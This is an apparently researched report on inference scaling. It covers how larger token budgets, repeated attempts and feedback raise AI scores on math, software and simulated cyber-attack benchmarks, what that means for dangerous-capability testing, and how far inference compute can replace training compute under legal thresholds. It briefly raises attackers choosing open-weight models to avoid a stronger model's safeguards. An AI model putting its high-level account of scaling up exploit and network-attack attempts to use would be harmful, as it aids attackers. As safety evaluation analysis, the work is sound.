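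### Which dangerous capabilities respond to repetition

Extra attempts should greatly raise a model's success rate at finding software flaws and writing exploits. The attacker can work on a private copy of the software, success is usually obvious, and a failed attempt uses up only compute. A low success rate over a few runs is therefore least reassuring for these tasks.

Breaking into a live network is different because a failed attempt can alert the defenders, so the success rate on the first attempt matters more. But an attacker who doesn't care which organisation they hit can try hundreds and needs only one with weak defences. Online fraud works similarly, since each new target is another attempt and the fraudster knows the deception worked when someone pays.

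A biology or chemistry protocol can look right but be wrong, and finding out may take weeks of skilled laboratory work. A novice with a thousand protocols therefore has no easy way to pick out the good one. Repeated attempts help more with the parts that software can score, as when MegaSyn searched for toxic molecules, though scoring errors limit the results. Longer reasoning can still improve a single protocol, so a tester who discounts repeated attempts in this field should give the model a large token budget.

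Only some AI research can be scored automatically. An agent can try hundreds of changes to a training program and keep the fastest version, but choosing a research question worth months of effort takes judgement that no automatic score provides.

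## What tests at a single token budget miss

Most published scores measure performance at a single token budget. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that such a score is enough for most purposes if performance levels off well before that budget, but less useful if performance is still climbing. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, the AI researcher Noam Brown argued that single scores now hide trends that matter for safety.

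Readers often can't tell whether a published score has levelled off or would still rise with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI collected 61 published sources on the benchmarks they planned to use, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit. They then measured scores over a wide range of budgets.

### How the experiment worked

The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro involves making changes to real software, and FrontierMath contains expert-level math problems whose answers a program can check. In HealthBench, an AI judge grades medical advice against doctors' criteria. The fifth benchmark was Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions.

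McFadyen and colleagues also reused earlier AISI runs on two cyber tests, bringing the total to 12 models. One test has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other is The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

Token budgets ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. In the main experiment, the model summarised its earlier work whenever its context passed 130,000 tokens. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if it kept giving the same one.

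Each model tried each task five times with feedback and five times without. The feedback showed whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. All the cyber runs included feedback on whether the model had succeeded.

A run counts as a success once it gives a right answer, so the curves can't fall. This scoring is generous in the runs without feedback, because a right answer earns credit even if the model later switches to a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

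### How much the usual budgets hide

The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the larger one in the experiment. The ± figures show the spread across models. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because some budgets grew far more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
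| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result is the least reliable because it comes from only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is fewer than one and a half problems. The spread across models is almost as large as the average gain, so some models gained very little. The Humanity's Last Exam result is firmer evidence because it comes from 100 questions, though the models differed widely there too.

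McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets above their usual levels would improve scores on the two software benchmarks very little. This looks right for SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling an already large budget added a third of a point. On TerminalBench, the gain was small mostly because the budget increase was small. The researchers converted the longest time limit in normal use, 3.3 hours, to 7.3 million tokens, and the experiment's budget of 10 million is only 37% larger. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rise more on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam.

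Most TerminalBench tasks also get much less than 3.3 hours, since the median time limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Testing at a large usual budget therefore misses little capability only if the tester gives the model that budget on the hard tasks. Testing at a small usual budget can also miss little, as the HealthBench results show.

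### What counts as a plateau

To judge whether a model was still improving when its budget ran out, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, dividing the gain from the last doubling of the token budget by 0.3 gives the gain a tenfold increase would bring at the same rate. Growth below 1 point counts as weak. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Every model levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens, and the other three benchmarks gave mixed results.

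One point per tenfold increase in tokens is a low threshold for counting a model as "still improving". A model made 355 capture-the-flag runs (71 tasks, five times each), so each run is worth 0.28 points. If two of those runs first succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens, the model would meet the threshold. On The Last Ones, one extra step in one of the five runs would be enough. At 1 point per tenfold increase, a thousandfold larger budget would add only 3 points, so a model can count as "still improving" when more tokens would barely raise its score.

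A small rise in the average score can hide a large change on one task. If a model goes from never solving one capture-the-flag task to always solving it, its average rises by only 1.4 points. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, that change could matter more than the average.

Flat curves need as much care to interpret, because most runs without feedback ended in repetition. On HealthBench, all of these runs ended before using their 10 million tokens, which is why the curve is flat at its right-hand end. But on TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used the whole budget, and scores were still rising.

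The stopping rule was also fairly strict. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, ended the run if it judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. A determined user could start again or suggest a new approach.

### The cyber tests

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, provides better evidence than the plateau measure that cyber tests need large budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have saved a few dollars a run but reported that the models could not solve those tasks.

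AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Larger budgets therefore kept helping, but each further gain of the same size took twice as many additional tokens as the one before. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software running them.

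The Last Ones requires a much longer chain of work. The agent must map the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine, reverse-engineer software, and copy data out of a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues report that the original study of the range (Folkerts and colleagues, 2026) used between 10 and 100 million tokens a run, with five to ten runs per model and a cost of about $80.

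AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

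No model that AISI tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million would therefore have recorded no complete attacks, even from models that finish a third or more of the time at 100 million. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as much compute as one run of 100 million, but on this evidence only the long run could finish the attack.

The early version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version had levelled off. This plateau probably reflects the test's limit more than the model's, since a run that has completed all 32 steps cannot score any higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

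These results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-defended networks. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the only downside of a long, clumsy run is the tokens it uses.

Results from the newest models have weakened this objection. *Zero Energy*, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved, is a harder AISI range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run.

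### Why long tasks fail first

For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person would take. The two rose together, though with a lot of variation. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, while still allowing full attempts at short ones.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, separates two reasons for rising inference costs. Models are taking on larger jobs, and they may also be spending more on a job of a given size, relative to what a person would charge. The first reason matters more for The Last Ones, because a model that gets 10 million tokens for a 20-hour attack may have to stop before the work is done, as a person would if given only an hour.

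Time limits can have the same effect. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write good training tasks for other models, which is a part of AI research. Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time limit went from 45 minutes to three hours. The extra time mainly helped it set the right difficulty. The agent had to have the target model try each draft to learn how hard it was, then adjust the draft and repeat. Terminal-Bench tasks, its weakest group at 45 minutes, improved the most, so the ranking of its strengths also depended on the limit.

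### How newer models use larger budgets

A newer model can improve on an older one in reach, efficiency or reliability, which McFadyen and colleagues measured separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks. Reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them.

They estimated how each changed with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest for a task of average difficulty.

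| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, the improvement was concentrated on harder tasks, which usually take more tokens. A fixed budget can therefore hide progress. Suppose an old model can solve five easy tasks out of ten, and a new one can solve the same five plus three hard ones that take 20 million tokens each. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, both score 50%. With a limit of 50 million, the new model scores 80% and the old one stays at 50%.

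A small fixed budget will still pick up some of the progress between model generations, because a more efficient model can do more with the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues give efficiency less weight than reach and reliability, but the saving in tokens on the cyber tasks was large. Even on the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

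To see which effect is larger, the researchers also measured how quickly each model's score rose with token budget once the model had begun to solve tasks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models nearly always gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. The same was true, less consistently, on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, while the other three benchmarks showed little or no trend. Ruiloba Portilla similarly found that the largest budget models can use has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. The evidence that fixed budgets understate progress is therefore strong for cyber tasks, fairly strong for mathematics and command-line work, and weak elsewhere.

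AISI's estimates of time horizons suggest how large the error could be for cyber tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, so one that seemed to double every five months would actually be doubling about every three.

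The direction of this effect is credible, but these figures for its size could easily change with a harder set of tasks. When AISI described its cyber tasks in May 2026, the longest took an expert 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon would be longer than any task in that set. AISI also reported then that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, within 2.5 million tokens. That is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at the same budget, unless the model was failing shorter tasks or the two-hour figure describes a fitted trend rather than the best model.

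AISI knows that a limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do. It keeps the limit partly so that results stay comparable over time, and partly because without it the best models solve too many of the tasks for anyone to calculate a horizon. Results under this limit are useful for tracking a trend but would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Feedback and fresh starts

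The next table covers two test design choices other than the size of the token budget. It shows how much scores rose when models could submit more than one answer, and what happened when the researchers split the largest budget into ten shorter, independent runs. A task counts as solved if any of the ten runs solves it.

| Benchmark | Gain from more submissions, no feedback (points) | With feedback | Gain from ten short runs over one long one | Total tokens at which ten runs do better |
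|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 | 23,000 |

Feedback made by far the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where McFadyen and colleagues gave the models no tools. Without tools, a model can't test its answers, so being told "wrong" is useful and keeps it searching. Some of the gain may just be elimination, since a model can try plausible answers until one is accepted. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where a model can run code to check its work, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

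Whether a test should give feedback depends on the threat. It was realistic for the cyber tests to tell models whether they had succeeded, since an exploit writer can usually find out too. A novice with a biology protocol usually can't, so for a knowledge test in biology the 9-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is a better guide than the 25-point one. Even 9 points is too high, because it counts right answers that the novice might not recognize.

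Short, independent runs did best on tasks that take little work. On Humanity's Last Exam, they overtook a single long run at 219,000 total tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they needed at least 23 million, because each run has to be long enough to make progress. Their advantage also shrank in newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Testers who prefer many short attempts because of results from older models could now be choosing the weaker method.

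Errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, probably inflate the large gain on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of two stronger models, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. A task counted as solved if any of ten runs scored above 0.38, so one large enough error in the model's favour could pass it. If the errors follow a bell curve, an answer really worth 0.25 would pass about a quarter of the time. The researchers argue that errors in both directions cancel out, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten runs. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because the judge accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

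### How far a flat curve can be trusted

HealthBench is the closest of the seven benchmarks to a test of biological or medical knowledge, but its flat curve may not mean that small budgets are enough for such tests. McFadyen and colleagues say the cause could be a real lack of knowledge, a judge that cannot recognise better answers, agent software that doesn't suit the task, or some combination. The models also had no tools. A model that can search the literature or run design software has more ways to use extra tokens, so its curve might look quite different.

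All the main experiments used one simple agent program, which the researchers chose because it works across benchmarks. They describe their results as a conservative lower bound. A better program could raise scores at any budget and turn a flat curve into a rising one.

The budgets are still small compared with what a serious attacker could afford. According to slides for a Stanford course (2026), safety evaluations typically spend less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. At $80 a run, that would pay for 125,000 attempts at The Last Ones, or for fewer runs much longer than 100 million tokens. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software and got further than earlier models could. Extrapolating a curve from $80 to $10 million spans five orders of magnitude, and a curve that is still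 rising at $80 could level off anywhere in between.

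## How far inference compute can replace training compute

If extra inference compute makes a model more capable, a model trained below a legal training-compute threshold might do what lawmakers expected only from models above it. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, made this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025). How much this weakens such thresholds depends on how much training compute a user can replace with inference compute, and on which tasks.

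### Ord's argument

Ord converts inference compute into training compute with a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference compute

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, is given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 60 times the threshold.

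A larger training run makes a model more expensive to run on every task, but a user can save extra inference compute for the few tasks that matter. Ord expected the threat to start with someone using perhaps 100,000 times the usual inference compute on a handful of important tasks. Lawmakers can't easily fix this by adding inference compute to the threshold, because a threshold on training compute applies to a model, whereas inference compute depends on who is using the model and for what.

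Ord saw plateaus as the main limitation, because many techniques stop helping at some point however much compute the user adds. But he expected AI companies to find ways quickly to keep performance improving with more compute. His example was OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini on a set of abstract puzzles without its performance levelling off. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra inference compute from that of o3's better training.

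Eight months later, Ord (2025) was more cautious in a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. It says that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds, whereas the first version said it threatened to break the whole approach. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference compute, so the most capable models will probably still be ones with large training runs. Ord is still concerned about misuse. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs strong performance on only a few tasks, and inference scaling lets more models reach the necessary level.

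### The trade-off curve

On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, the combinations that reach a given score on a test, such as 70%, form a roughly L-shaped curve. The middle of the curve slopes downward because a model trained with more compute needs less inference compute to get the same score. At both ends, more of one kind of compute no longer makes up for less of the other.

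The line turns straight up at its left-hand end because a model with too little training either never produces the right answers or can't pick them out from the wrong ones, so more attempts don't help. It goes flat at the right-hand end because even a very well-trained model has to write out one answer, and further training can't reduce inference compute below what that takes. The useful stretch between the two ends often spans a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*.

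In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. They studied five techniques, including repeated attempts, step-by-step reasoning and searching through possible moves in a game. The table gives their estimates in orders of magnitude.

| Type of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute needed |
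|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very concrete skills | about 1 | 1–2 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts | about 2 | 2–3 |
| Tasks with cheap checks and cheap repeated attempts | 3–4 | 5–6 |

Ord's example, in which a 10²⁴ model matches a 10²⁷ one, requires saving three orders of magnitude of training compute. Only the last row allows such a saving, and it requires at least 100,000 times the usual inference compute, not 10,000. Villalobos and Atkinson observed this pattern only in programming problems and formal mathematics, but they named hacking as another task where it might apply. They had little confidence in the estimate because they had extended their curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

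The amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute can also change as performance improves. Villalobos and Atkinson trained programs to play the board game Hex, using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. For weak players, searching about 40 times longer made up for ten times less training. The ratio was different for strong players, and at perfect play there was only one efficient combination of training and search, so more of one could not make up for less of the other.

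Combining two techniques saves more than using either alone, but usually less than the sum of their separate savings, because they often work in the same way. For example, searching through moves and sampling many answers both rely on running the network repeatedly. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude, unless checking answers took little compute.

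Replacing training compute with inference compute is worthwhile only if the user has few enough tasks. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per task, and one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs 30 times as much. Training the second model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but each task takes an extra 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The second model uses less compute in total until it has done about 310 million tasks. An attacker with a few dozen targets would therefore use less compute with the second model, although a company with many customers would soon use more.

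Needing more inference compute per task limits some kinds of harm. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. That would hold back a fraud scheme aimed at millions of people, but not someone who needs one working exploit.

These estimates predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on some science and mathematics tests, a non-reasoning model would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. Developers get this gain by changing the weights so that the model uses inference compute better, so a user who only gives an older model more tokens may gain much less.

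### A test with recent models

Ruiloba Portilla checked Ord's argument against public test results in August 2026, during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has a stake in the result because its governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Ruiloba Portilla took scores and output-token counts for many models from Artificial Analysis, and estimates of their training compute from Epoch AI. He used four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He divided the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for separate bands of training compute and for each half-year of model releases.

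For every release period, scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off or fell. Newer models scored higher at the same token budget, as did models with more training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models in the 10²⁵ FLOP band needed 111,300 tokens, while those in the 10²⁴ band needed 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or 1.2. The corrected figure still falls within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two orders of magnitude, but it makes the exchange slightly easier than the post and Ord's rule imply, since both give 1.4.

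Neither figure is precise. Each band of training compute covers half an order of magnitude, so a model in the higher band could have used 3 to 30 times as much training compute as one in the lower band. A factor of 14 in tokens could therefore correspond to between 0.8 and 2.3 orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate.

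Counting tokens also overstates how much inference compute the less-trained models use. If both models were compute-optimal, the one trained with a tenth of the compute would have about a third of the parameters, so it would use about a third of the compute per token. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much compute.

A more basic problem is that the data are observational. Ruiloba Portilla compared the best scores from different models instead of raising one model's token budget, and those models also differ in age, training data and post-training. The models that use the most tokens have often been trained to reason at length, so some of the apparent benefit of extra tokens may come from that training. Taking only the top ten also leaves out models that used many tokens and did badly.

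The flattening is only partly evidence of a limit on the models, because leading models already score over 90% on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, and no score can exceed 100%. The data also leave out repeated attempts, which Villalobos and Atkinson thought could replace the most training compute. The results are therefore good evidence that longer answers have diminishing returns on these tests, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who makes thousands of attempts and can check each one.

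### Two models from the same family

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two open-weight models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much training compute (4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 5.5 × 10²³). The larger model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller one uses 3.6 billion, so a token from the larger model takes only about 1.4 times as much compute, and comparing their inference compute by counting tokens is reasonably fair.

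Both models usually scored higher when they reasoned for longer, but the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model could already do well on the easier tests, while the larger one could make better use of extra tokens on the harder tests.

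Each of these slopes comes from only two settings per model, low and high reasoning effort, so the fivefold difference could easily be smaller or larger. If the pattern holds, a model that gains little from extra tokens on hard tasks can't use them to make up for missing training there. According to the post's closing discussion, inference compute replaces training compute most effectively on harder, longer tasks, but the post's measurements suggest that it does so least effectively there.

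### Smaller models that caught up

Goemans and colleagues take a less reassuring view, citing two cases in which extra inference compute closed a gap between models. If this happens often, an attacker could use an open-weight model instead of getting past the safeguards of a stronger commercial one.

One case comes from Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with four billion parameters, and had it combine its own attempts at a problem:

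1. The model writes 16 solutions.
2. The software draws 16 random sets of four solutions, and the model writes an improved solution from each set.
3. The 16 new solutions replace the old ones, and the process repeats until there have been ten rounds.
4. The software picks one of the final solutions at random.

The method has the model write 160 solutions instead of one, and rereading earlier solutions takes further compute. Nobody tells the model which solutions are right. Its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 rose from 43.9% to 73.2%, and its score on HMMT, a harder mathematics competition, rose from 27.2% to 47.6%. On some tasks, this brought it level with o3-mini at its high reasoning setting.

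Most of the AIME gain didn't need the new method, since a majority vote over 160 answers scored 68.3%. On HMMT, the vote reached only 35.0%, so combining partly correct solutions improved the score substantially. The gains were much smaller on programming problems (49.6% to 56.7%) and on a test of graduate-level knowledge (41.9% to 47.4%).

Venkatraman and colleagues also found a limit to the method. Over successive rounds, the success rate of a single solution approached the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 solutions was right. That share stayed fairly constant on the mathematics tests, so the model was mostly spreading correct answers it had already found rather than solving problems that all 16 attempts had got wrong. This is the left-hand end of the trade-off curve in practice. Starting with more solutions raises the limit, but the model then needs more rounds to reach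 it.

A short training run can raise the results further. Venkatraman and colleagues trained the same model for 300 steps on mathematics problems and puzzles, including practice at combining several solutions. With the ten-round method, the retrained model clearly beat the original on four of five tests, including a programming test, even though the extra training included no programming problems. Training without practice at combining solutions usually made results with the method worse. The end of the curve therefore isn't fixed for anyone who has the weights and enough compute for some extra training.

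The match with o3-mini doesn't show how much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace. OpenAI has not published o3-mini's training compute, and the Qwen model came out about six months later, so better training methods and data may explain part of the result. The larger model was also tested without the technique, which improved other models, including larger ones, when Venkatraman and colleagues applied it to them. With it, Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from 37.8% to 59.3% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, beating Google's high-compute Deep Think mode at about a tenth of the cost.

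Goemans and colleagues' other case is DeepSeek-V3.2, which they say beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the winning model was a variant called Speciale, which DeepSeek trained separately, only on reasoning data and with a smaller penalty for long answers.

| Test | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro | Speciale's tokens relative to Gemini's |
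|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.5× |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 99.2% | 97.5% | 1.7× |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 94.4% | 93.3% | 1.7× |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 84.5% | 83.3% | 2.5× |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.7% | 90.7% | 2.1× |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 2701 | 2708 | 3.5× |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 91.9% | 2.0× |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.6% | 37.7% | 2.3× |

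Speciale beat Gemini only on the four mathematics tests, by less than two points on each. The ordinary V3.2 lost to Gemini on all eight tests. Giving the ordinary model more tokens would not necessarily have produced Speciale's results, because Speciale has different weights. Its results show what a developer can achieve by combining some extra training with longer answers.

The result is still a problem for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. V3.2 descends from DeepSeek-V3. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek then trained V3.2 on almost another trillion tokens and spent over 10% of the pretraining cost on post-training. The total is roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting the training of an intermediate version.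 A model trained with less than half the threshold's compute therefore matched Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest closed models of late 2025, at competition mathematics. Google has not disclosed Gemini 3 Pro's training compute, so nobody outside the company knows how much more it used than Speciale.

On tests of knowledge, Speciale still scored six or seven points lower despite using about twice as many tokens. DeepSeek attributes its weaker general knowledge to less training compute. The small Qwen model also gained far less on knowledge than on mathematics, and Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that need specific facts from their basic estimate. Longer reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never learned. A model with less training is therefore at a disadvantage on a dangerous task that depends on obscure facts, unless it can look those facts up.

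### What happens as the price falls

The exchange rates are in compute, but users pay in money, and the price of a given result is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two.

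These figures include the effect of switching to a newer model. In Roodman and Bye's example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with o3 in January 2025. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that less than 18 months later, a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop. Someone still running o3 would have saved far less. When the weights stay fixed, costs fall mainly because chips and the software that runs the model improve. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score fell six times faster than the price of computing power.

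The rate at which costs fall also varies widely. In the o3 example it is about 80-fold a year, far above the average. Ruiloba Portilla estimated a median of 73-fold a year for Artificial Analysis's general index, but his estimate ranged from 27-fold to 32,000-fold depending on how he weighted the data and whether he included one outlier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated 5- to 10-fold a year. After one year, the $10,000 result could therefore cost about $2,000 at a 5-fold rate or about $140 at Ruiloba Portilla's median.

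Ord suggested that open-weight models would become less attractive, and less dangerous overall, if users had to pay for a lot of inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, in reply to a related argument of his, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls so fast that the burden may not last. This reply is persuasive when an attacker can use the cheaper model. If the cheaper model is closed and has working safeguards, the attacker has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, which currently takes months. A high price per success therefore gives only temporary protection, even if the original model never becomes much cheaper to run.

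### How far a model below the threshold can reach

Ruiloba Portilla's results and the cases from Goemans and colleagues are compatible because they concern different questions. If every model gets the same extra inference compute, those with more training usually stay ahead, so a training-compute threshold is still a fair way to find the most capable models. But an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, and that model may be below the threshold.

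For most reasoning tasks, the evidence suggests that extra inference compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute, and perhaps two. With 10 to 100 times the usual inference compute, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could plausibly match a similar one trained with 3 × 10²⁵, though only the second is above the EU's threshold. Ord's jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ goes beyond anything measured on recent models, and the plateaus are evidence against unlimited substitution. The jump is most plausible for tasks such as exploit writing, where an attacker can check thousands of attempts with little effort. The evidence for those tasks is an extrapolation from 2023, so it can't confirm or rule out a jump that large.

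A regulator concerned about what models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do should therefore also look at models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, especially those trained to reason at length. Ord tentatively suggests two thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP for all models, and a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training equips them to use a lot of inference compute. He concedes that this would make the rule less clear-cut, and so less useful, because someone would have to decide which models the lower threshold covers.

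## Inference compute spent during training

Developers use extra inference compute while a model is still in training, just as users do after its release. What the model learns this way stays in its weights, so later users benefit without repeating the computation. A developer can repeat the process many times, which makes it hard to say when training has finished and the tests are due. The model may also be doing important work inside the company long before customers can use it.

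### From attempts to training data

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. Many methods also make failed attempts less likely. The model has to write out every attempt before the program can score it, so part of the training compute is spent on inference.

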